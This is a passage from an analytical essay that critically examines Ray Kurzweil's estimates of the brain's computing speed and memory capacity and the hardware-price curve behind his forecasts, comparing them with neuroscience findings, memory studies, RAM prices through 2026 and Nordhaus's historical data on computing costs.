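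That is safe only if the theory is right. Kurzweil says in the Fortune interview that all of the neocortex runs the same algorithm, and he grants that this goes against the spirit of much neuroscience. His best evidence is that one area can take over the work of another. In people blind from birth, for example, the area that normally handles edges and shading processes language instead. This is a good reason to think that different areas share a method, but it is little evidence of how much computing the method takes. An estimate of 300 or 30,000 calculations per cycle would also fit.

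In a self-interview on the book's website, *About The Author*, Kurzweil also says that AI has not matched the brain's ability to build the hierarchy for itself, and that most hierarchical hidden Markov models have relatively fixed connections. The software behind his 3,000 therefore mostly lacked an ability he considers essential to the neocortex, and nobody knew how much computing that ability would add.

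The 2012 figure also leaves out most of the brain's neurons, because Kurzweil concentrates on the neocortex, which he puts at 80 percent of the brain, and omits the cerebellum. By the Texas figures, the cerebellum alone would need at least five times his 2012 total. The omission matters because Kurzweil's idea of human-level ability includes physical movement, which the cerebellum coordinates, though a machine that only has to converse might have little need for it.

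He nevertheless presents the result as confirming his earlier estimate. In the self-interview, he says he derived about 10^14 in 2005 and used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 to be conservative. He says the new method gives 10^14 again, but does not mention the cerebellum estimate of 10^15. In the 2012 book, he still calls 10^16 one of the more conservative estimates and notes that Japan's K Computer had reached it.

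### The figure in 2024

Kurzweil lowered his working figure to 10^14 calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's blog review. The reviewer reports that Kurzweil says at least twice in the book that if this turns out to be too little, computers will soon afterwards be fast enough to simulate the activity of the proteins in every neuron.

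By 2024 Kurzweil had dropped the safety margin he used in 2005 and relied instead on continued growth in computing to make up for any error. Neuroscience was still not certain enough to make a margin unnecessary.

Kurzweil also changed some of his inputs. *The Singularity is Nearer* puts the speed of neural processing at several hundred cycles per second, whereas his 2012 calculation used 100. At 300 cycles per second, the 2012 calculation would give about 3 × 10^14, which is still 10^14 to the nearest power of ten.

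The reviewer objects that Kurzweil says too little about the cerebellum and nothing about the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion that people need in order to make decisions. The reviewer sees little sense in modeling the rest of the brain until researchers understand these parts. This objection is stronger against the software forecast than against the estimate of the brain's computing power, because a poorly understood region may still take little computing to simulate. The limbic system makes up only about 1 percent of the brain by the reviewer's figure, so it would have to need an extraordinary amount of computing for its size to change the total much.

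### Do the neurons matter, or the molecules?

In chapter 9 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil replies to several critics who think a simulation has to include much more of what happens inside neurons.

Thomas Ray, a zoologist who also works on evolutionary algorithms, argues that nobody can separate the brain's computing from the processes that keep it alive. The blood supply feeds the brain and also delivers hormones that act as signals. A neuron's membrane holds the cell together and also carries its electrical signals. If Ray is right, Kurzweil can't set aside most of a neuron's complexity as life support.

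Kurzweil answers that hormones are easy to include. They carry very little information, and the level of a hormone in the blood affects many synapses at once, so a program can represent it with a few numbers. This works well for hormones but less well for the processes listed by Anthony Bell, the neuroscientist who rejects the neuron as a separate level of computing. Bell's examples include molecular changes that alter how strongly a neuron responds to incoming signals, how readily it fires and in what pattern. These changes can differ between cells or synapses, so a program that had to track them would need far more numbers.

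Kurzweil's main reply to Bell is that the brain is simpler than it looks. He estimates that the human genome, once compressed, holds 30 to 100 million bytes of design information, less than some software of the time. A few rules, repeated billions of times with random variation, could produce the brain's complex wiring. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image that comes from one short formula.

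This reply doesn't bear on the 10^16 figure, because a short description can take an enormous amount of computing to carry out. The Mandelbrot set is itself an example, since a computer has to apply the formula repeatedly for every point in the image. The size of the genome may indicate how hard the brain's design will be to discover, but not how many calculations per second the finished brain performs.

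Kurzweil also says that simulations of brain regions use realistic mathematical models rather than the crude neurons of ordinary neural networks. This is a problem for his estimate, because neither Moravec's programs nor the Texas model used realistic neurons. If realistic neurons are necessary, the relevant figure is his 10^19, not 10^16.

Later research has strengthened the case that single neurons perform complex computations. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model neuron, a single hidden layer was enough, so much of the complexity came from that receptor.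 The result shows that a neuron is much more than a simple switch, but not that a brain region needs all of that complexity to do its job.

A more direct test is to replace some of the cells and see whether the circuit still works. Kurzweil mentions experiments in which networks that combined biological and electronic neurons behaved much like entirely biological ones. He calls them "strongly suggestive" but not definitive, which seems fair. If an electronic neuron can replace a real one, the molecular details it lacks don't matter for that circuit. Other circuits, especially in the cortex, may depend on those details.

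Kurzweil's 2024 book gives another example of a function that can take little computing. To catch a fly ball, a fielder could in principle solve the differential equations for the ball's path and their own movements. In Kurzweil's account, the cerebellum instead keeps the hand and the ball in a familiar relative position, speeding up the hand if the ball is dropping too fast. An engineer who knows this method needs much less computing than one who starts from the physics but, as with the artificial pancreas, has to understand the job first.

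#### Microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff look at a smaller scale than Ray or Bell. They propose that microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape, perform quantum computing, and that consciousness depends on it. Kurzweil replies that no evidence supports this. He quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calls the brain "a hot, wet place" and so a poor environment for the delicate states that quantum computing requires. Kurzweil adds that if brains did use quantum computing, engineers could build machines that do too.

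He then argues that microtubules would hardly affect his forecast. If they made neurons a thousand times more complex, computers would reach the brain's capacity about nine years later, and if they made them a billion times more complex, about 24 years later. (In chapter 3 he gives eight and 21 years for errors of the same size.) In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose put the potential capacity of the microtubules in a single neuron at 10^16 operations per second, as much as Kurzweil allows for the entire brain. For 10^11 neurons that makes 10^27, which is a hundred billion times his estimate and a hundred times more than his largest allowance would cover. But the evidence for their theory is so weak that this is little reason to raise the estimate.

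### What detailed simulation costs

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons needs about 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of simple firing neurons 10^18, a simulation of the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts 10^22, and one that also includes the cell's proteins 10^26. Kurzweil's 10^16 lies between the first two figures, and his upper bound of 10^19 is a thousandth of the figure for the electrical simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom were studying how to copy a particular brain, which is closer to uploading than to functional simulation, so their higher figures count against Kurzweil's 10^19 but not his 10^16.

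Their estimate for proteins also makes Kurzweil's 2024 fallback look much more distant than he suggests. Going from 10^14 to 10^26 takes about 40 doublings, which would take about 53 years at the 2024 book's rate of one doubling every sixteen months.

In 2025, Tadashi Yamazaki, co-author of the large cerebellar model that ran on four GPUs, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle led a team that simulated an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it divided each neuron into many linked segments to follow the electrical signals inside it. Fugaku, which can perform more than 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, took 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

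Running the model in real time would therefore take a machine with a top speed of about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is slightly more than Kurzweil's upper bound for a human brain, though a mouse cortex has only a tiny fraction of a human brain's synapses. Scaling up to 10^14 synapses gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for this level of detail. The true requirement is lower, because such programs use only part of a computer's top speed, and better software could reduce it further. But even if the team's program used only one hundredth of Fugaku's top speed, a human brain would need 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, fifty times Kurzweil's bound.

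## The memory figure of 10^13 bits

Kurzweil estimates memory separately from speed. He counts the things a person knows and multiplies by the storage each one needs, which gives 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes (TB). To estimate the memory needed to copy a particular brain, he counts connections instead and gets 10^18 bits.

### Counting chunks of knowledge

Psychologists use "chunk" for a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one, such as a familiar arrangement of chess pieces. Kurzweil uses the word for any pattern or item of knowledge, including a face. His calculation has three factors.

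1. An expert has mastered about 10^5 chunks in one field.
2. This professional knowledge is 1 percent of what the person knows, which makes 10^7 chunks in all.
3. Each chunk takes 10^6 bits to store, for a total of 10^13.

He supports the first factor with examples. A world-class chess master knows about 100,000 board positions, Shakespeare used 29,000 words with close to 100,000 meanings, and medical expert systems (programs that hold specialists' knowledge as rules) suggest a limit of about 100,000 concepts. The chess number goes back to a 1973 estimate by Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin, who extrapolated from a computer program that memorised chess positions. They estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Kurzweil uses the top of that range and calls the patterns board positions, although they were small groups of pieces.

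The second factor is an unsupported assumption. Kurzweil writes "as little as 1 percent", so he seems to have thought professional knowledge might be a larger share of what a person knows, which would make the total smaller. If it were everything a person knew, the total would be 10^11 bits.

The third factor, a million bits, comes from Kurzweil's experience designing expert systems and pattern-recognition software. A million bits is 125,000 bytes, enough for about 20,000 words of plain text. That is believable for a program that has to recognise a face from any angle, but it seems excessive for a single meaning of a word.

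Since the estimate is a product of three factors, a tenfold change in any one of them moves it to 10^12 or 10^14. If all three are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the correct figure is 10^10 or 10^16.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) provides an estimate to compare with the third factor. It calculates how much a learner's uncertainty about English has to shrink before the learner knows the language. The best guess for an average adult is 12.5 million bits, with bounds of about 0.8 million and 41 million. Grammar accounts for about 700 bits, and almost all the rest is word meanings, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words and idioms.

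At 300 bits each, Kurzweil's 10^7 chunks would need only 3 × 10^9 bits, less than 1/3,000 of his 10^13. But Mollica and Piantadosi counted the information needed to pick out the right meaning from the possible ones, while Kurzweil was estimating the space that knowledge takes up in a working program, which is rarely so compact.

Kurzweil later lowered the memory requirement. In *About The Author*, the self-interview for his 2012 book, he puts it at about 20 billion bytes (1.6 × 10^11 bits), a sixtieth of the 2005 figure. That is nearly 70 bytes for each of his 300 million pattern recognisers. With 16 connections per recogniser, each connection gets about four bytes, just enough to record which other recogniser it leads to. He doesn't mention in the interview that the estimate had fallen so far.

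### Counting connections

Kurzweil gets his higher figure by multiplying 10^14 connections by 10^4 bits each, to store "the connection patterns and neurotransmitter concentrations". The result is 10^18 bits, or 125,000 TB. This is 100,000 times the functional figure, whereas his two speed estimates differ by a factor of only 1,000.

Part of the gap comes from the allowance of 10^4 bits per connection, which Kurzweil does not derive. Recording which of 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes 37 bits, and measurements now suggest that recording its strength takes about five more. At 42 bits per connection, the total falls to about 4 × 10^15 bits. The remaining bits in the allowance would have to record chemical and structural detail. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, describes three ways to record a synapse: the neurons and terminals it joins, those plus their positions,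 and those plus their positions and sizes. None of these includes chemical concentrations, and nobody knows how much of that detail a copy of the brain would need.

The remaining factor of about 400 arises because the 10^18 figure describes the brain's tissue, regardless of its function, while the 10^13 figure describes only what a person knows. By Kurzweil's numbers, the brain has ten million connections for every chunk of knowledge, so each connection accounts for a tenth of a bit on average. Many connections may store the same memory together, and others serve the senses, movement and the regulation of the body.

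#### How much one synapse can hold

The figure of about five bits for a synapse's strength comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues' 2015 paper, *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Most of the synapses there are on spines, small knobs on the receiving neuron's dendrites, and stronger synapses have larger spine heads.

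The team looked for axons that had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals on the same cell, so if experience sets their strength, they should match. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts a synapse. The analysis covered 17 pairs from three rats. Head sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8 percent, although the largest heads in the tissue had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

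Bartol and colleagues used these two numbers to work out how many sizes can be distinguished. They spaced neighbouring sizes about 17 percent apart, so that an ideal observer would distinguish them correctly 69 percent of the time. The range then holds 26 sizes (log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26), which carry log2 26 = 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed this kind of data with a different statistical method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

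At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses would hold about 5 × 10^14 bits, fifty times Kurzweil's functional figure. This is a large extrapolation, from 17 pairs of synapses in one part of a rat's brain to every synapse in a human brain. Synapses also often fail to pass a signal on, so the brain can't read a synapse's strength instantly. Bartol and colleagues calculated that setting a strength this precisely may require averaging over several minutes of activity.

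A synapse can also store information in where it grows, which *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (2014) separates from the information in its strength. If a new synapse can form on any one of 1,000 cells, the choice of cell carries about ten bits, twice as much as the strength. Estimates for the wiring as a whole vary enormously. *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) gives 10^20 bits for a cortex in which any of 10^10 neurons could connect to any other, but calls this absurd as a practical scheme. If each neuron can make or break connections with only ten others, the capacity is 10^11 bits.

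### Measuring what people remember

In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated memory from what people could remember, without counting synapses. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out. Merkle (1988) explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true/false or multiple choice, that could detect even vague memories. Their results were compared with those of people who had never seen the material, to correct for lucky or intelligent guesses. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning.

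The learning rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. At the same rate, a person would need about 160,000 years to learn Kurzweil's 10^13 bits.

Landauer's estimate is better evidence about functional memory than a count of synapses, because it starts from what people can do. Merkle points out that having a great many synapses does not show that all of them add to memory. But a test can detect only the knowledge it covers, and Landauer's left out physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Lawrence Hunter published a critique in 1988, and Landauer conceded the main limit in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

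A machine would also need whatever a brain has before it learns anything. Kurzweil puts the information in the genome at 100 million bytes, which is less than 10^9 bits, so this would add little. If he and Landauer are both right, a few billion bits could in principle describe a person's knowledge and the design of the brain that acquired it. A program that used this information quickly would need more memory, but it's hard to say how much more.

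| What is counted | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.5 megabytes |
| Memories that tests can detect, over a lifetime (Landauer) | just over 10^9 | a few hundred megabytes |
| Pattern recognisers in the neocortex (Kurzweil, 2012) | 1.6 × 10^11 | 20 gigabytes |
| Chunks of knowledge (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10^13 | 1.25 TB |
| Strengths of 10^14 synapses, at 4.7 bits each (Bartol and colleagues) | 5 × 10^14 | 60 TB |
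| Connections in full detail (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10^18 | 125,000 TB |

Kurzweil's figure of 10^13 bits is far above what memory tests can detect and somewhat below what synapses could hold. It is therefore a reasonable guess for the size of a program, but it could be off by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction.

### The price of RAM

Kurzweil's forecast for 2018 was about RAM, a computer's fast working memory. He took the date from the semiconductor industry's road map. For $1,000 to buy 1.25 TB, the price of RAM had to fall to 80 cents per gigabyte (GB).

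Ordinary memory modules cost roughly $10 per GB at the start of 2018, so $1,000 bought about 100 GB, a twelfth of the forecast amount. Prices were high at the time. Gamers Nexus' *RAM Price Report* (2018) found that DDR4, then the standard type, was back at its launch price. Prices later fell, but even seven years later they had not reached the 80 cents per GB that the forecast implied. Inflation makes little difference, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth only about $1,300 in 2018.

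| Date | Price per GB | RAM for $1,000 | Share of 10^13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, as forecast | $0.80 | 1,250 GB | 100% |
| Early 2018 | about $10 | about 100 GB | 8% |
| September 2025 | $2.69 | 372 GB | 30% |
| March 2026 | $11.56 | 87 GB | 7% |
| October 2026 | $14.06 | 71 GB | 6% |

The prices for September 2025 and March 2026 come from the Battlepenguin blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), whose author paid $86 for a 32 GB kit and saw it on sale for $370 six months later. The October price of $449.97 for the same amount of memory comes from Warwick's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450* (2026).

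Two things went wrong with the forecast. The first was that prices began to fall more slowly around 2010. In the book, Kurzweil says the amount of DRAM (the usual kind of RAM) that a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* confirms that rate as the long-run average. In one set of prices from 1957 to 2018, the price per gigabyte fell by about 36 percent a year. From 2010 onwards, however, it fell by only 15 percent a year, a doubling time of more than four years, and a second set of prices shows 12 percent. If the price had kept falling by 15 percent a year from its September 2025 level, it would have reached 80 cents in about 2033.

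Instead it rose, because AI data centres began to buy memory faster than manufacturers could make it. Battlepenguin attributes the consumer shortage to manufacturers switching production to high-bandwidth memory, a fast type used alongside AI chips. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. Buyers therefore paid about four and a half times as much per unit of memory.

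Some prices rose even more. According to PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%*, a 2 GB DDR4 chip went from about $3.20 in March 2025 to about $74 roughly a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* lists a 128 GB kit at $3,399, or nearly $27 per GB. At that price, 1.25 TB would cost about $33,000. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that the computer scientist Daniel Lemire had found memory prices back at 2007 levels, which he called a "historical anomaly".

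If the anomaly passes, the slower trend since 2010 may resume. But the shortage also shows a weakness in Kurzweil's argument that heavier spending on computers makes prices fall faster. New memory factories take years to build, so a surge in spending can raise prices in the meantime. In this case it reversed more than seven years of price declines.

### Disk and flash

Kurzweil's target was easy to meet with other kinds of storage. Hard disks cost about 50 cents per GB in 2005, when the book came out, so $1,000 already bought 10^13 bits (1.25 TB) of disk space. Flash memory, which is much faster than a disk, cost roughly 20 to 30 cents per GB in 2018, or at most about $375 for 1.25 TB. The shortage has affected flash too. *Why RAM and SSD Prices Tripled in 2026 (and What to Do)* (Wood, 2026) reports that flash drive prices roughly tripled during the year. They had fallen so far by 2025, however,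 that 1.25 TB still costs well under $1,000.

Whether flash is fast enough depends on how the program uses its memory. If a person draws on only a few chunks at a time, most of the 10^7 chunks can stay in flash until the program needs them. A fast consumer drive reads about 5 GB per second, or 40,000 of Kurzweil's chunks, which looks ample for a conversation.

In his 2012 theory, however, all 300 million recognisers work at once, about 100 times a second. A program that followed the theory literally would have to go through all 20 GB on every cycle, or 2 TB per second. That is hundreds of times too fast for such a drive and too fast for ordinary RAM as well, so memory speed, rather than size, would limit the program. The 20 GB would have cost about $200 at early 2018 prices and about $280 in October 2026.

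## The price curve and the dates it gave for brain-equivalent hardware

Kurzweil took the date for affordable memory from an industry road map, but drew his own curve for processing speed. The curve shows how many calculations per second $1,000 bought over the twentieth century, and he extended it to 10^16. The book gives 2025, 2023 and about 2020 as dates for reaching that point.

### The model

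The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, expresses that law in a few equations. V is computing speed per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and c1 and c2 are constants.

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Computer power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), so V = c1W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computer power, so dW/dt = c2V. Substituting c1W for V gives dW/dt = c1c2W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0e^(c1c2t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start and t is time. V grows at the same exponential rate.

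Kurzweil assumes that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W). He calls this conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. If a new type of circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better algorithm doubles it again, the computer becomes four times as fast.

In this version the doubling time never changes, but Kurzweil's data show it shrinking. He therefore adds N, the resources that the world devotes to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too: N = c3e^(c4t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources as well as to computing speed, so dW/dt = c2NV, and the solution has one exponential inside another:

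W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)e^(c4t)]

This is double exponential growth. The growth rate of W is proportional to N, so whenever resources double, the doubling time of price-performance halves.

Kurzweil also derives a double exponential in another way. He argues that the value of a network with n users grows as n × log n, and adds a term of that form to the growth of knowledge. He also considers stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W^2, which would make knowledge (W) infinite on a definite date, but he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. A double exponential stays finite at every date, so Kurzweil can get a date from it only by choosing a threshold, such as 10^16 calculations per second.

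### The formula fitted to past machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes plotting the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers. He used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up is a factor of ten and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points curved upwards instead. By his reading, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

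The appendix gives a formula for the curve, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4. For 2023, the inner power is 3.4^1.23 = 4.505, so the exponent is 6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03, and $1,000 buys just over 10^16 cps.

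| Year | Exponent | Speed for $1,000 (cps) | In brains of 10^16 cps | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | about 1 | | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 × 10^9 | one four-millionth | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1 | 0.9 years |
| 2029 | 18.1 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 120 | 0.8 years |
| 2045 | 24.4 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 240 million | 0.7 years |

The row for 2029, the year Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, leaves room for inefficient software. A $1,000 computer should by then be able to run a brain program that wastes 99 percent of its calculations.

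The formula fits the data better than it fits the model. In the formula, the growth rate rises by only 1.2 percent a year, so the doubling time takes 57 years to halve. Under the model, resources for computing would also have grown by 1.2 percent a year. But Kurzweil reports in chapter 2 that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 percent a year from 1958 to 2002. Even after inflation, revenue doubled every five or six years. If revenue is a fair measure of resources, the doubling time for computing should have halved about eight times over that period, but in his formula it fell only from two years to a little over one.

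Most of the extra money must therefore have gone into something other than faster progress. One plausible explanation is that improvements became harder to find as the easy ones ran out, so the industry had to spend much more to keep up a similar pace. The model has no term for this growing difficulty. Kurzweil could make his forecast without the model by simply extending the curve, but then the only reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking is that it shrank before.

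The fit was also loose by the time the book appeared. In chapter 2, Kurzweil says that in 2004 he used a $2,000 notebook computer that ran about 2,000 million instructions per second, or 10^9 for each $1,000. The formula gives 26 times as much for that year and passes 10^9 in 1998. Notebooks cost more than desktop computers of the same speed, which may explain part of the gap. If the formula gave 10^9 cps per $1,000 in 2000 instead of 10^9.4, and otherwise stayed the same, its date for 10^16 would move from 2023 to 2025.

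### 2025, 2023 or 2020

Kurzweil reads the 2025 date off his chart of the exponential growth of computing in chapter 3. The appendix formula gives 2023. Both dates rest on much the same trend, and a two-year gap means little in a forecast of this kind. Both are for general-purpose computers that a buyer owns outright.

Kurzweil moves the date from 2025 to "around 2020" by counting two further sources of computing power. The first is application-specific integrated circuits, chips designed for a single kind of calculation, which already generated the moving images in video games. He estimates that they can raise price-performance a thousandfold for very repetitive work, which would make the date about eight years earlier, and he expects much of a brain simulation to be repetitive. The second is idle computers. He writes that at least 99 percent of the computing capacity on the internet was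 going unused, so harnessing it could add another factor of 100 or 1,000.

Kurzweil claims a thousandfold gain from chips and a hundredfold gain from idle machines, but he doesn't apply them in full. Together they multiply to 100,000, and by the formula, a gain that large would have let $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2006. His date of 2020 is cautious given the gains he claims, because reaching 10^16 that year takes only nine times the formula's value.

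The argument from special-purpose chips is sound but limited. A chip that does one job can leave out the circuits for all the others, but engineers can make this gain only once. It raises the whole curve without making it steeper, and it helps only if the brain's functions turn out to suit such chips.

The argument from idle computers is much weaker. Kurzweil's curve already includes the full speed of a $1,000 machine, including the 99 percent that its owner doesn't use. One person can borrow the spare capacity of a thousand neighbours, but the neighbours can't all do the same, so sharing doesn't change what $1,000 of hardware can do. At most, the argument shows that a few early users could have had 10^16 cps before everyone else.

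In Chapter 3, Kurzweil mentions another shortcut, analogue computing, which Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology pioneered. If voltages represent numbers directly, a single transistor can multiply two of them, whereas a digital circuit needs thousands. Kurzweil adds that analogue circuits take a long time to design, so most researchers prefer software.

The choice of brain estimate affects the dates about as much as these shortcuts do. In chapter 2, Kurzweil says that personal computers might match the brain before 2020 with a less conservative estimate. By the formula, $1,000 buys 10^14 cps in the middle of 2016 and 10^15 near the end of 2019.

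### How much an error in the brain figure matters

Kurzweil's claim that the estimate need not be accurate follows from exponential growth, under which even a large underestimate delays the forecast dates only briefly. The delay is the number of extra doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. A millionfold increase takes about 20, and a billionfold increase about 30.

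In the notes to chapter 3, Kurzweil starts from one doubling a year, which gives ten years for a factor of a thousand. He shortens this to eight years because the doubling time is slowly falling. Each further factor of a thousand takes slightly less time than the one before, so he gets 15 years for a factor of a million and 21 years for a factor of a billion.

The appendix formula gives similar delays. It reaches 10^16 in late 2022, 10^19 in 2031, 10^22 in 2039 and 10^25 in 2046. The last three dates are about nine, 16 and 24 years after the first. Kurzweil uses the nine- and 24-year figures in chapter 9 when he answers the argument from microtubules.

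| Doubling time | Brain figure 1,000 times too low | A million times too low | A billion times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking (notes to chapter 3) | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| Shrinking (appendix formula) | 8.6 years | 16.4 years | 23.5 years |
| Fixed at 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Fixed at 1.5 years | 15 years | 30 years | 45 years |
| Fixed at 2.5 years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |

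If the curve holds, Kurzweil is right that the choice between 10^15 and 10^17 hardly matters, because the dates differ by only about six years. But this depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows. If the doubling time is fixed at 2.5 years, a thousandfold error shifts the date by 25 years, three times what he allows. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^22 for simulating the electrical behaviour of neurons would then mean a delay of 50 years, instead of 16 on Kurzweil's curve.

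A slower trend also pushes back the date from which the delay is counted. Going from the formula's 10^9.4 cps in 2000 to 10^16 takes 22 doublings. At 2.5 years per doubling, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in about 2055 and 10^19 in about 2080. Kurzweil's argument therefore reduces the effect of errors in neuroscience only by relying more on the price trend. In the billionfold case, the trend has to continue until 2046, when price-performance must be doubling every eight months. Nothing in his data had improved at anything near that rate.

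The shrinking doubling time affects the first date less than later ones. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years, its value in 2000, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in 2026, only three years later than the formula predicts. The date for 10^26 cps, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together, would move from 2049 to about 2066.

### Did progress really accelerate?

The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled a longer record of the same kind in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compared the cost of computing on more than 200 devices, starting with clerks who added by hand. He found that the cost barely fell before the Second World War. The trend broke around 1944, and costs have fallen very fast since, but not at a steadily increasing rate.

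The table shows the doubling times implied by his rates next to those from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period. The rates are logarithmic, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (Nordhaus) | Doubling time | Doubling time by Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
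| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Nordhaus's data support Kurzweil's rate for the end of the century, close to one doubling a year, and confirm that progress was faster after 1980 than in the decades before. But the doubling time got longer for forty years after the Second World War, and it was slightly longer in the last period than in the one before. The acceleration consists of two jumps, one in the mid-1940s and one in the mid-1980s. A smooth curve fitted to a period of slow growth followed by a period of fast growth will bend upwards, and extending it will forecast more acceleration even if growth has been roughly steady since the jump.

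Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, provide better support for Kurzweil. They analysed six long historical records of progress in information technology and found growth faster than exponential, so the upward bend is unlikely to be an accident of his 49 machines. Their finding doesn't show whether a steady process or a few jumps caused the bend, since a record with a break like Nordhaus's would also fail a test for constant growth.

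#### Which machines to plot

Kurzweil's choice of machines affects the early part of the curve because he plotted famous machines, which were not necessarily good value. His 2001 account begins with the equipment for the 1890 US census, which, as Nordhaus points out, could only count, not subtract, multiply or divide.

Ordinary office machines did far more calculation per dollar than Kurzweil's curve implies. Nordhaus cites a 1909 report by the Burroughs company in which a clerk worked six times as fast with an adding machine as by hand. On his scale, a computer that runs a million instructions per second is about 150 million times as fast as hand calculation, so the adding machine's speed was equivalent to about 0.04 instructions per second. Kurzweil's formula for 1909 gives 0.00005 cps per $1,000. The adding machine would lie on his curve only if it had cost about $800,000 in constant dollars,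 which is implausible because manufacturers made some 120,000 calculators in that decade. Nordhaus warns of large errors in his data from before 1945, with estimates for the same machine differing by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size are far too small to explain the difference.

Adding cheap office machines to the curve would raise its early points and flatten its first forty years. Kurzweil's gentle bend would become a sharp turn in the 1940s, as in Nordhaus's record.

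*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a forum post, makes the broader complaint that Kurzweil picked technologies that improved exponentially and left out the many that did not. Commenters list aircraft speed, drug discovery and construction costs among the omissions. This is a fair objection to a law that is supposed to cover all of technology, but it has little bearing on the hardware forecast, which depends only on computing continuing to improve.

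The acceleration did not continue in the standard processors that Coyle and Hampton (2023) tracked. Their paper, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 and found that costs fell more slowly from the mid-2010s, when the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula drops below one year.

### S-curves and successor technologies

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objects to extending any exponential so far. Natural growth, in his view, follows an S-curve: it starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic function, which Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, writes as

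X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

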